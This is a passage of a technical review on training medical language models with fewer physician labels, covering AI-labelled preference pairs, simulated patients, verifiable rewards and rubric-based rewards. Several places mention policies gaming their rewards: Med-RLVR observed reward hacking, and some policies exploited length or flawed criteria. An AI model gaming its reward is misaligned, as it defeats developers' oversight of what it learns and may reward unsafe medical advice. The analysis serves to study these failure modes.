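Adding the 16,872 questions required no further labelling by physicians and raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 2.8 points, more than the physicians' revisions had. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept total training fixed and varied the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000. Scores rose at every step, with the largest gains below 5,000. A developer with a fixed budget for physicians should therefore probably spend it on a wide range of questions before paying for more detailed checks on a few.

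## Training reward models with fewer physician labels

In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model for AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, on 4,483 preference pairs from six sources. Clinical experts compared the answers in only about a tenth of those pairs.

| Task | Pairs | Answers compared | Source of the label |
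|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a single-visit dialogue | 470 | AMIE's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's | Clinical experts |
| Reply in a single-visit dialogue | 2,184 | AMIE's or Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Advice on a cardiology case | 1,473 | AMIE's and an expert's | Expert's answer wins by default |
| Advice on a breast cancer case | 100 | AMIE's and an expert's | Expert's answer wins by default |
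| Explanation of an exam answer | 191 | Two by Med-PaLM 2, an older Google model | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Summary of a patient's record | 65 | Two by Med-PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Gemini supplied 54% of the labels, and another 35% came from the rule that the expert's answer is preferred. If experts had judged all 2,654 dialogue pairs at half an hour each and $100 an hour, the dialogue labels would have cost about $133,000 instead of $23,500.

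A reward model trained with the default rule may learn the shortcut that Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found, because experts wrote shorter and more specific answers than AMIE did. For the cardiology pairs, Palepu and colleagues rewrote AMIE's answers in the experts' style, which should remove much of that difference. They don't mention doing this for the breast cancer pairs. The rule also mislabels a pair whenever the expert gave the worse advice, and nobody checks for that.

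Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled dialogue pairs by scoring each reply from 1 to 7, and it had generated some of those replies itself. When Palepu and colleagues used the same model to compare management plans during development, it rated machine-written plans above the experts' reference plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average. They attribute this partly to a known bias towards synthetic text. That bias matters less for the dialogue pairs, where machines wrote both replies, but a bias towards the model's own style or towards longer replies could still affect the labels.

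The experts' dialogue labels also came only from conversations about 464 common conditions, while the policy was trained on 13,104 prompts that covered those and 628 uncommon ones. Only Gemini labelled dialogues about the uncommon conditions. A general model's medical knowledge is probably weakest there, so Gemini's cheap labels replaced physicians' labels where physicians had most to add. Every dialogue prompt was a stored conversation from a single visit, so training didn't cover what happened after the policy asked its own questions.

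### What AMIE's trial measured

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) later compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios, each with three text-chat visits by a patient actor. Specialists who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the physicians.

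These plans are poor evidence about the reward model. A separate component wrote them by retrieving clinical guidelines, drafting four plans and merging the drafts. The reward model was used to train the component that talks to the patient. Ratings of the conversations are more relevant, and there too specialists and actors preferred AMIE far more often than they preferred the physicians, with about half of the comparisons tied. But AMIE also had supervised fine-tuning on simulated consultations, and it planned, drafted and revised each message before sending it, so a comparison with physicians cannot isolate the effect of the reward model.

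The result casts doubt on the default rule, which assumes that a human expert's advice is better than AMIE's. But the physicians in the trial were generalists, and the version of AMIE they were compared with could consult guidelines, so the rule may have been sounder for the cardiology cases.

Liévin and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system and had a language model grade simulated consultations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model, held substantially better conversations than the AMIE system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They conclude that some of the medical post-training may not be strictly necessary as base models improve. If so, a developer might gain more by changing the base model than by buying more labels, at least on the qualities that an automated grader can detect.

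### Assuming that the doctor's reply is better

Bhujel used the default rule for every pair in PrivMedChat. The physicians' replies came from a public collection of online consultations. For the rejected replies, he prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as the non-expert and give brief, general guidance without discussing the possible diagnoses in detail.

Bhujel then discarded rejected replies that had fewer than ten words, repeated themselves or contained phrases such as "I am an AI", and limited the generated replies to lengths that matched the physicians'. He also dropped pairs whose two replies were too similar in meaning, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 between their embeddings. An optional last step kept only pairs in which the physician's reply scored clearly higher on a formula that included the density of medical terms.

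The length limit removes one shortcut, but the other steps may create new ones. The rejected replies are deliberately vague, so a reward model can separate the pairs by rewarding specific diagnoses and medical vocabulary. It might then give a high score to a reply that confidently tells the man with the tight chest that he has costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage. The similarity filter makes this worse because it can remove pairs that differ only in a dose or a single word such as "not", and those pairs would teach a reward model to notice a dangerous detail.

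The paper is also unclear about how Bhujel built the final pairs. The main text describes the procedure above, but in the paper's summary of the algorithm, the base model writes all the candidate replies and a language model chooses the winner. The discussion of limitations mentions "a limited amount of expert annotation", although the method is supposed to need none.

### What privacy costs

Old consultations cost little to use because physicians have already written them, but they contain patients' details, which a trained model may memorise and leak. Bhujel protected these details with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the finished model. At each training step, the method caps the influence of every example and adds random noise to the total. The parameter ε measures the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

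Bhujel applied this to supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning. The table compares the results on 500 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts physicians' replies, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, "yes" | Accuracy, "no" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 37.3 |
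| RLHF without privacy | 63.6% | 82.6% | 52.0% | 20.1 |
| RLHF with privacy, ε = 7 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% | 24.5 |
| RLHF with privacy, ε = 1 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% | 25.3 |

Private training removed the improvement in accuracy. Like the starting model, the private models answered "yes" to almost everything. Measures of overlap with the physicians' wording hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the loss. Accuracy was already only 55.0% after private supervised fine-tuning at ε = 7, so noise in the reward model probably did not cause the loss.

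The private reward model may still have improved the conversations. At ε = 7, three language models acting as judges gave the replies an average overall score of 2.86 after reinforcement learning, up from 2.48. Safety scores rose from 2.57 to 3.1. However, automated checks found harmful advice in 0.50% of replies after reinforcement learning and 0.25% before it, averaged over the four privacy levels. This difference is too small to show harm or benefit.

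The tests also showed little practical gain in privacy. Attacks designed to identify training examples did little better than chance against any of the models, private or not, and none of the models reproduced any of the 25 secret strings that Bhujel had planted in the data. The private models do offer a formal guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Choosing which answers experts see

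Alibaba tried to direct experts' time to the answers where a label would help most, rather than replace the experts with a rule. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model with separate reward models for helpfulness and honesty, which here means medical accuracy. The team separated the two because annotators can easily tell which answer is more helpful, but finding factual errors is expensive.

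The honesty reward model improves in a loop:

1. Annotators check a set of answers, each with written reasoning and a score. A generative grader, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score, learns from these examples.
2. The grader scores several new answers to each question, and the researchers turn the clearest differences into preference pairs.
3. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trains on these pairs and on others that people have labelled.
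4. The reward model scores more answers. Those with wrong or ambiguous scores go back to the annotators, whose labels improve both models.

The last step is a form of active learning, in which a model's own results determine what people label next. It should make each label more useful, but it can miss errors that the grader and reward model share. If the grader usually attributes exercise-related chest tightness to a pulled muscle, the reward model will learn the same error from the grader's pairs. It will then give the dangerous reply a high score rather than an ambiguous one, so the reply won't be sent to an annotator. People have to find such errors another way, such as by checking a random sample of confident scores.

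For helpfulness, Li and colleagues collected tens of thousands of prompts from users and had annotators compare answers from several models. When the policy learned to earn reward by writing longer answers, they labelled samples of its new output and retrained the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of adding fresh labels in this way, but the labelling costs continue for as long as training does.

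The researchers also saved effort on prompts. About 20,000 of the 80,000 prompts in this stage were general ones from user logs, and they favoured those whose answers received widely different scores. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance suggests that a policy learns faster from such prompts.

After training, QuarkMed scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 for honesty (2.40 against 2.24 out of 3) but slightly lower for comprehensiveness (2.56 against 2.60). These scores do not show what the labelling loop contributed, because the comparison has no version of QuarkMed trained on human labels alone. Li and colleagues also do not report how many labels the loop saved. They say the gains from reinforcement learning were concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, while counselling, long-term planning and patient education remained "under-optimized".

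In *RLTHF* (2025), a study of general data, a language model labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels helps to find the ones that are probably wrong, and people correct them. The paper claims nearly the same result as full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. At that rate, 50,000 medical comparisons would need 3,000 to 3,500 physician labels.

Medicine may need physicians to check more than 7% of pairs. On the UltraMedical test, the human annotators disagreed with GPT-4 on 21% of the pairs. Even if every pair physicians checked had a wrong label and they corrected it, checking 7% would leave 14% wrong. The test deliberately included close pairs, and newer models should make fewer mistakes, so the share left wrong could be much smaller. The kind of mistake matters too, because a consistent preference for confident answers in the labels would also affect the reward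 model meant to flag the wrong ones.

*GFRIEND* (2025) has a generative reward model reason many times about each pair in a small human-labelled set, then uses the better and worse lines of reasoning as additional training data. This could reduce the cost of labelling and might help the model learn why one answer was preferred. However, the additional data covers no new patients. The medical test set was also small, so it provides little evidence about how the method performs on patients or conversations unlike those in the training set.

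### Using the learned reward model only where it is needed

According to *Baichuan-M1* (2025), the Chinese company Baichuan also reduced its dependence on preference labels by using fixed rules to reward its medical model's answers wherever a program could check them, such as a diagnosis from a textbook case. It used a learned reward model for the remaining questions, and included experts' knowledge of each field in the preference data to try to reduce reward hacking.

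The learned reward model was also used only in the third stage of reinforcement learning, with PPO. The first stage trained the policy to produce reasoning that made the known correct answer more likely. The second used a version of direct preference optimisation that works on individual tokens. DeepSeek likewise added preference rewards only near the end of training.

This approach saves labels on questions with known answers and limits the time the policy has to exploit a flawed reward. It does not help with open-ended questions, where the reward model still has to generalise from the experts' preferences.

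Baichuan's use of reward models before reinforcement learning is riskier. A medical reward model also checked synthetic text for the model's initial training, and rejected text was revised until it passed. If that reward model favoured a wrong treatment or an overconfident tone, the policy could have learned it during initial training, and a KL penalty during reinforcement learning would not correct it. QuarkMed's developers also used reward models to select example answers, but medical experts then reviewed and corrected the selected answers.

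### Physicians' rules, applied by a language model

AI feedback, in which a language model produces the preference labels, costs the least when physicians only write the labelling rules. *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such rules improve a language model's labels for medical dialogues.

They took 4,000 points from real online consultations. At each one, they paired the doctor's reply with an alternative written by ChatGPT, and kept three rounds of conversation after each reply. They then expressed physicians' preferences as a flowchart in which the doctor collects information, recommends tests if a diagnosis is not yet possible, then makes the diagnosis and explains the treatment. Throughout, the doctor should give reasons, answer the patient's questions and actively seek information.

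The flowchart became six rules. With five worked examples for each rule, GPT-4 scored every reply 0, 1 or 2 for compliance. One version of the total gave a rule only a tenth of its normal weight if the reply had failed an earlier step. If a reply gave the man with the tight chest a well-explained diagnosis before asking him anything, the diagnosis would earn 0.2 points instead of 2. Dou and colleagues also proposed adding the scores of later replies in the conversation, with less weight the later they came:

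total = score of this reply + d × score of the next reply + d² × score of the one after, and so on

Here d is a number between 0 and 1. This is a sensible way to value a question, but ChatGPT generated both the replies and their continuations, so the continuations might not resemble the trained policy's conversations.

A third method used no rules from physicians. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each patient, then chose which of two replies fitted the plan better. In about 60% of cases it judged the two equivalent and wrote a better reply itself.

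Dou and colleagues used each set of labels to train a seven-billion-parameter model, then tested each model on 72 simulated patients. GPT-4 played the patients from detailed scripts and gave information only when asked. Each conversation lasted at most five rounds, and people then scored it against a checklist. The table shows the percentage of checklist items that each model covered.

| Labels used in training | Symptoms | Tests | Diagnoses |
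|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4's direct choices | 6.6 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 with the flowchart's rules | 24.1 | 41.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 with a plan for each patient | 32.1 | 58.6 | 67.5 |

When trained on GPT-4's direct choices, the model became worse at finding out about symptoms because it had learned GPT-4's bias towards giving advice over asking questions. The rules corrected this and required only one flowchart and a few worked examples. Performance also improved on patients who were not in the training data, which is better evidence of generalisation than accuracy on held-out pairs, though 72 scripted patients are a small sample.

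The third method did best without any rules from physicians, but it had an advantage besides better labels. GPT-4 wrote new replies as well as making judgements, and each case judged equivalent could produce three training pairs. The policy was therefore partly imitating GPT-4's questions. Because the experiment used direct preference optimisation, it shows which labels trained a better policy but not how well a separate reward model would generalise from them.

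GPT-4 is now an old model, and later projects have used both approaches. Google used Gemini's direct choices for AMIE, while Lyu and colleagues used physician-edited principles that accounted for urgency.

The 2024 flowchart has no branch for emergencies, and its rules favour collecting more information before a diagnosis. A language model that applied them correctly could rate another question above telling the man to call an ambulance, even after he said that the tightness woke him at night. More labels from that model would reinforce the mistake. GPT-4's individual plans could allow for an emergency, but only if GPT-4 recognised it, because no physician checked the plans.

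## Rewards from checkable answers and simulated patients

Dou and colleagues still had to turn physicians' rules into preference labels. Verifiable rewards, such as a point for a correct diagnosis, require neither preference labels nor a learned reward model that could misscore an unfamiliar reply. However, they do not reward the policy for qualities that the check does not measure.

### Exam answers

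Multiple-choice exam questions are the simplest case. The policy reasons, picks an option, and receives a reward if the option is correct. *Med-RLVR* (2025) describes an early trial of this method with a three-billion-parameter model. The method matched supervised fine-tuning on questions like those in training and was eight percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but only from one set of exam questions to another. The researchers also saw reward hacking, so a fixed answer key does not prevent it.

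Guessing makes the reward noisy. A policy that can solve 40% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest will get 55% right on average. Of those correct answers, 27% will be lucky guesses, and training will reinforce the faulty reasoning behind them. *Beyond Multiple Choice*, which studies general models that read images, proposes having a language model rewrite such questions without the options, while keeping the answers checkable where possible. Training on 20,000 rewritten questions gave the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests and about six points more on open-ended ones.

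An answer key also leaves out most of what a patient needs. Suppose the known diagnosis for the man with the tight chest is stable angina, which is chest pain that narrowed heart arteries cause during effort. A reply that says only "stable angina" earns the full reward of one point. It would earn no more for telling him when to call an ambulance and no less for frightening him. The reward also discourages the model from acting on doubt. If angina is 60% likely, naming it earns 0.6 points on average, while asking for more information earns zero.

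*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a format that allows for some uncertainty. The policy gives a ranked list, and its reward depends on how high the correct answer appears, for example one point for first place and half a point for second. Adding diseases to the end of a list never lowers the reward, so the researchers also checked for lists of more than 100 items. None of the models trained on mixed formats wrote lists that long.

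In the same experiments, training on a mix of question formats did not beat training on a single format in most cases. Combining multiple-choice questions with ranked lists gave better results on multiple-choice and open questions than training on either format alone, but adding multiple-choice questions to open ones improved only the open answers.

Developers also combine checkable questions with open-ended ones. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) uses 10,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and 10,000 open-ended prompts that GPT-5 Chat wrote from published case reports. The model earns the reward on a multiple-choice question by matching the correct answer exactly, and a judge scores its open-ended replies against a rubric. Its developers expect the exam questions to strengthen reasoning and the rubrics to improve open-ended replies. Only the rubrics can reward safety advice and tone, because exact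 matching doesn't measure them.

### Free answers checked against a reference

A short free answer can be right without matching the reference word for word. Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, built a reward for such answers to questions about medical images:

reward = w₁ × format + w₂ × judge + w₃ × similarity + w₄ × image type

The reward has four parts, each scored 0 or 1 and given its own weight. The judge, a small language model (Qwen3-4B), decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. The similarity part is 1 if embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The other two parts reward the required layout and the correct type of image, such as an X-ray.

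In one test question used by Mullappilly and colleagues, the reference answer is "Low perfusion" and the model wrote "Low blood flow or less perfusion". A judge accepts this answer, which an exact match would reject. The similarity reward could be too generous, though. "Left" and "right" may produce very similar embeddings, so an answer that names the wrong side might still receive the similarity reward even if the judge rejected it. The researchers argue that combining several signals makes reward hacking less likely than relying on one.

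MediX-R1, an eight-billion-parameter model from Mullappilly and colleagues, averaged 68.8% over 17 benchmarks, against 68.4% for Google's medical model MedGemma 27B. The lead comes from the six image benchmarks, where MediX-R1 averaged 49.2% against 43.3%. On the 11 text benchmarks, it averaged 79.4% against MedGemma's 82.1%. A larger judge from the same family as the training judge graded these results, so any leniency the two share would raise the scores. Mullappilly and colleagues say that human expert evaluations also supported the results.

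None of these methods helps when there is no reference answer to compare the reply with. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) lists designing rewards for open-ended clinical questions as an unsolved problem, since several answers may be acceptable. A reference answer is also useful only if the question contains enough information to answer it, and the man with the tight chest has left out most of that information.

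### One simulated consultation

A simulated patient can supply the missing information when the policy asks for it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DoctorAgent-RL this way in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The policy and the patient are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The patient model has a case file, while the policy starts with only the opening complaint.

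Suppose the file describes the man with the tight chest. The policy gets a random limit of two to ten turns and is told after each turn how many remain. It asks one question at a time, and the patient model answers from the file. The consultation ends when the policy gives a diagnosis and advice or runs out of turns. The table shows how one consultation might be scored.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
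| The patient answers three questions | +3 |
| The policy repeats a question and the patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| The diagnosis is "stable angina", the same as the reference | +5 |
| The advice partly matches the reference, with an F1 score of 0.4 | +2 |
| Total | 8 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between the policy's text and the reference, and the reward is five times F1. The policy also loses two points for breaking the rules on question format and five for reaching the limit without a diagnosis. GRPO then compares several consultations with the same patient. Unlike training on stored consultations, this training covers the histories that the policy's own questions produce, so it directly addresses the shift that builds up during a conversation.

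Feng and colleagues based the reward on word matching to prevent reward hacking, but this can misjudge a diagnosis. "Unstable angina" would earn half of the five points here, even though it is an emergency. "Coronary heart disease" would earn nothing, although it is the usual cause of angina.

They also call the reward for answered questions an efficiency reward, but it doesn't penalise extra questions. Nine answered questions would earn nine points, almost as many as a perfect diagnosis and perfect advice. If the man said the tightness had woken him last night, the policy should stop asking questions and send him to hospital, but stopping with five turns left could lose it four points.

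One reason to reward individual questions is that a reward given only at the end carries little information about which question helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches in simple simulators, where the researchers gave up clinical realism so that they could calculate the best strategy exactly.

On 2,082 test cases, DoctorAgent-RL averaged 53.9 out of 100 for its diagnoses and advice, higher than every other model tested, including GPT-4o. The average was 6.5% lower without reinforcement learning and 5.5% lower without the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. Training with a fixed turn limit lowered the score by only 1.2%, but the policy then kept to that limit even when given a different one. A language model graded the answers, and the simulated patient was the same kind used in training, so the tests measure how well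 the policy learned to question that simulator.

### Rewards for less effort and better understanding

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added physicians' workload to the reward. Its seven-billion-parameter model starts from a vague complaint and selects what to find out next. It answers questions that need only medical knowledge and refers tasks a program cannot do, such as an examination or a blood test, to a physician.

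In the last stage of training, DxDirector generates several possible next steps from the same point. Steps that lead to a correct final answer receive a higher reward than steps that don't, and among the correct ones, the reward is higher for steps that need less help from physicians. In tests on written cases, with GPT-4o supplying results from the full record, DxDirector requested about three clinical operations per case, while general commercial models requested between four and eight.

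| Test | Cases | DxDirector's accuracy | Accuracy of a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 22,901 | 36.2% | 33.0% (o3-mini) |
| Difficult cases from a medical journal | 344 | 38.4% | 30.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Hospital cases | 1,500 | 63.5% | 47.3% (DeepSeek-R1) |

The general models are now old, and they had only a prompt to guide them through a procedure that DxDirector was trained on. Even so, the results show that a model can make fewer requests without being less accurate.

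Rewarding a policy for saving effort could still make it less safe. Suppose one attempt at the man's case includes a blood test to rule out a heart attack and another skips it. If the correct diagnosis is stable angina and both attempts reach it, the one without the test gets a higher reward. The policy would learn to order the test only if skipping it caused enough wrong diagnoses in training. Xu and colleagues run a separate model alongside DxDirector to detect high risks, so that a physician can take over.

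They also report that 97% to 98% of the operations DxDirector requested were useful. They counted an operation as useful if it appeared in the specialists' case report, so a sensible precaution that the specialists had not taken would not count as useful.

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the reward on a simulated patient's quiz score. Its system, NoteAid-Chatbot, explains hospital discharge notes. GPT-4o-mini plays a patient who talks to the chatbot and then takes a multiple-choice quiz about the note. If the man had gone home after treatment for his heart, a quiz question might be which symptoms mean he should return to the hospital.

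Training used no human labels. GPT-4o-mini produced 10,000 synthetic notes with their quizzes. Supervised fine-tuning used 8,000 of them, and reinforcement learning with PPO used the other 2,000. This is cheap, but GPT-4o-mini might answer some questions from its own medical knowledge, which would reward the chatbot for things it never explained.

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average message shrank from 169 tokens to 31, while its score for covering medical content rose from 0.195 to 0.291. That score is the number of topics covered divided by the logarithm of the message length. Shortening the messages would by itself multiply the score by about 1.49, which accounts for the whole increase. The chatbot therefore covered about as many topics per message as before, in messages less than a fifth as long.

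Its score for communication, which includes building a relationship and responding to emotions, rose from 0.039 to 0.055. The shorter messages alone would have raised it slightly more, so the underlying quality probably fell a little. Jang and colleagues also report some decline in these skills, which the quiz did not reward.

### Criteria written during the conversation

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a way to reward safety and communication as well as the diagnosis. Baichuan trained its 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in three stages, first on questions with definite answers, then on open-ended questions with written criteria, and finally with simulated patients.

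Clinical experts selected criteria for an initial set of cases and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Language models expanded this set, and Baichuan used the result to train a model that writes criteria for new cases. In the last stage, this model writes criteria for a section of the conversation after each exchange, and a judge then scores the policy's next reply.

If the man says that the tightness woke him last night, the new criteria could include telling him to call an ambulance. This would solve a problem with DoctorAgent-RL's reward, provided the model that writes the criteria detects the emergency. Baichuan reports that its criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time on 100 cases. But GPT-4.1 made the comparison and counted criteria as matching if they covered the same dimension of quality, so a criterion with the wrong medical content could still count as a match.

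Scoring one reply at a time also gives up an advantage of simulation, because a question earns reward for looking appropriate when the policy asks it, regardless of what it later reveals. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which compares several such systems, lists Baichuan-M2 as training on fragments of conversations, whereas DoctorAgent-RL trains on consultations of up to ten turns. Baichuan says it plans to extend its method to whole conversations.

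Baichuan also removed the KL penalty so that it would not limit the growth of the reward. That leaves the policy freer to exploit any flaw in the criteria. Replies became too long because the policy learned to cover everything, so Baichuan added a bonus for shorter replies that already score well enough. The bonus equals 4 divided by the square root of the length in tokens, so a 400-token reply gains 0.2 points and a 1,600-token reply gains 0.1, on top of a criteria score between 0 and 1.

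The model scored 34.7 on HealthBench-Hard, behind only GPT-5's 46.2 at the time. This score does not isolate the effect of the simulated patients, because the earlier stages could also have raised it. HealthBench grades a single reply to a stored conversation, so it does not test a full interview.

### How faithful the simulated patients are

A policy can learn to question a simulated patient and still do badly with patients who behave differently. Feng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether their patient model revealed details nobody had asked about or left out important ones. Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the models tested at withholding unrequested details and close to the best at answering fully.

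These checks measure how well the patient model follows its file, but a real patient might forget that he woke at night or mention it only as he is leaving. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot fully reproduce patients' emotions or inconsistent descriptions.

The files may also fit their diagnoses too neatly. The researchers started from real Chinese online consultations and added symptoms that fitted the diagnosis, because the original doctors had not asked about everything. The added symptoms give the policy more to discover but make each case more typical of its disease. The reference diagnoses apparently come from the same consultations. If a doctor misdiagnosed a patient, the added symptoms would make the mistake look correct, and the policy would earn reward for repeating it. Bilingual clinicians checked the test set, but Feng and colleagues do not describe a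 similar check of the training set.

Baichuan tried to vary its simulated patients by adding personalities and social backgrounds to files drawn from real medical records. For example, a patient who is short of money might resist expensive treatment. When DeepSeek-V3 played patients with these details, it stayed in character better but revealed more private information and departed from the medical facts more often. Small models also leaked information and ended conversations at the wrong time.

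To control this, Baichuan split the simulator into three parts. One decides when to end the conversation, another writes the patient's replies, and the third checks them against the file. Baichuan reports a better balance between personality and accuracy than DeepSeek-V3. However, its personality score measures consistency with the script, not resemblance to real patients.

### Results outside the simulator

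Feng and colleagues also tried DoctorAgent-RL with 20 real patients, who consulted it online about their own health problems. Its diagnosis exactly matched the reference for 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The trial shows that the system can work outside the simulator, but not that simulated training improved the result, because there was no comparison model.

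DoctorAgent-RL also showed signs of transfer on HealthBench, where it scored 22.3%, well above its starting model but still low. Lyu and colleagues started from a newer and smaller model that already scored 40.6%, though the two results may not be strictly comparable. A better base model may therefore matter more here than practice with simulated patients.

Physicians' ratings of the other systems are weaker evidence about consultations. Experts compared Baichuan-M2 with gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex Chinese hospital cases. They preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations. They preferred its safety in 34%, slightly more often than they preferred gpt-oss-120B's. The models received long written case descriptions, so the experts were not rating how well Baichuan-M2 questions a patient.

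Xu and colleagues tested DxDirector on 160 cases from a Chinese hospital, but GPT-4o agents replayed the patients' and specialists' recorded behaviour. GPT-4o also judged that DxDirector's diagnoses could replace the specialists' in 75% of cardiovascular cases. Three physicians reviewed a tenth of the cases and ranked the models much as the automated graders did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83. This agreement supports the ranking of the models more than the 75% figure.

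Jang and colleagues tested NoteAid-Chatbot more directly against its goal. They recruited people at a university to play patients and gave each one 15 minutes of text chat with an expert, a non-expert or the chatbot. The participants did not know which they were chatting with and could not see the discharge note. Afterwards they took a quiz written by experts. The researchers report that the chatbot taught people better than the non-experts did, so what it learned with a simulated patient was useful to real people, though these were not patients just out of hospital. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the quiz reward, because no group used the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning.

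## Scoring conversations against written criteria

A reward based on a known diagnosis or a quiz score covers only part of a good consultation. A developer can use a rubric to list the other parts and reward each of them. The experiments in *InfiMed-ORBIT* suggest that answer keys leave out a lot. Five small medical models, most of which had learned mainly from structured questions and reasoning problems, all scored 0 on HealthBench-Hard.

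### How HealthBench scores a reply

Each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench (2025) ends with a message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these replies and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a reply should do, and negative points penalise a mistake. The work took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026).

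A judge, normally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose the man whose chest feels tight after he runs gets this reply: "Narrowed heart arteries can cause this, so don't run until a doctor has seen you. It's probably just a pulled muscle, though, so try not to worry." The table shows how this reply scores against five invented criteria.

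| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest | 10 | No | 0 |
| Tells him not to run until a doctor has seen him | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains that narrowed heart arteries can cause this pattern | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks whether the tightness ever comes on at rest | 6 | No | 0 |
| Reassures him that the cause is probably harmless | −9 | Yes | −9 |

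The reply earns a net 5 of a possible 30 points, a score of 0.17. Without the reassurance in its last sentence, it would score 0.47. The reassurance alone would score −0.30. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and raises any negative average to zero, so a model with a published score of 0 may have lost more points than it earned.

The judge can make mistakes too. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 60,896 examples. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as often as the average physician did, and it did not rank in the bottom third of physicians for any theme.

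### How ORBIT turns criteria into a reward

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used criteria for training instead. For each medical or scientific question, their method has a language model write criteria and a judge mark the policy's answers against them. ORBIT applies the idea to medical conversations and shows the model that writes the criteria some examples by physicians. It works as follows:

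1. The researchers take a stored consultation and cut it off where the doctor should reply. Their main set has 2,082 consultations, which Feng and colleagues had already processed for DoctorAgent-RL.
2. An embedding model finds the ten most similar cases among about 4,000 from HealthBench, none of them from the Hard subset. ORBIT keeps the closest three, with their full rubrics.
3. The same model finds 50 individual criteria that seem relevant, and a second model picks the best 15.
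4. DeepSeek-R1 reads these examples and writes new criteria for the consultation, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Its instructions tell it not to copy.
5. In some experiments, the policy then writes eight trial replies. The researchers drop consultations that it already handles well, or criteria that it usually meets.
6. During training, the policy writes eight replies to each consultation. A judge, Qwen3-30B, marks every criterion, the points add up to a reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

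For the man with the tight chest, the search might find a HealthBench case about chest pain during exercise. DeepSeek-R1 could then adapt one of that case's criteria into the ambulance criterion in the table above.

ORBIT does not divide the reward by the points available, but doing so would make little difference, because all eight replies to a message would have the same divisor and GRPO's rescaling would cancel it. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the points from any criterion that all eight replies meet or all eight miss. ORBIT skips groups in which all eight replies earn the same reward, because they provide no training signal.

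The 2,082 consultations have 25,020 criteria, or about 12 each. One update uses 100 consultations and requires about 9,600 verdicts. At ten seconds per verdict, a physician would need almost 27 hours for a single update, and training lasted up to 500 updates.

Like Baichuan-M2, ORBIT has no KL penalty. When the policy's replies become too predictable, the researchers restart training from the best version so far and raise the sampling temperature by 10%, which makes the replies more varied.

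### What the training changed

The table shows HealthBench-Hard scores out of 100, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Three of the benchmark's five quality scores appear beside the total.

| Model | Total | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (starting model) | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| ORBIT, 2,000 consultations | 27.5 | 38.1 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
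| ORBIT, 8,000 consultations | 33.6 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 46.7 |
| ORBIT, 28,000 consultations | 37.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (training judge) | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 45.2 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 34.5 | 44.6 | 19.3 | 51.6 |

After training on 28,000 consultations, ORBIT's four-billion-parameter policy scored higher than Baichuan-M2, which is eight times its size. Even when trained on only 2,000, it scored twice as high as the model that had judged its replies during training. A policy can outscore its judge because it is easier to check whether a reply mentions an ambulance than to write a reply that mentions one unprompted.

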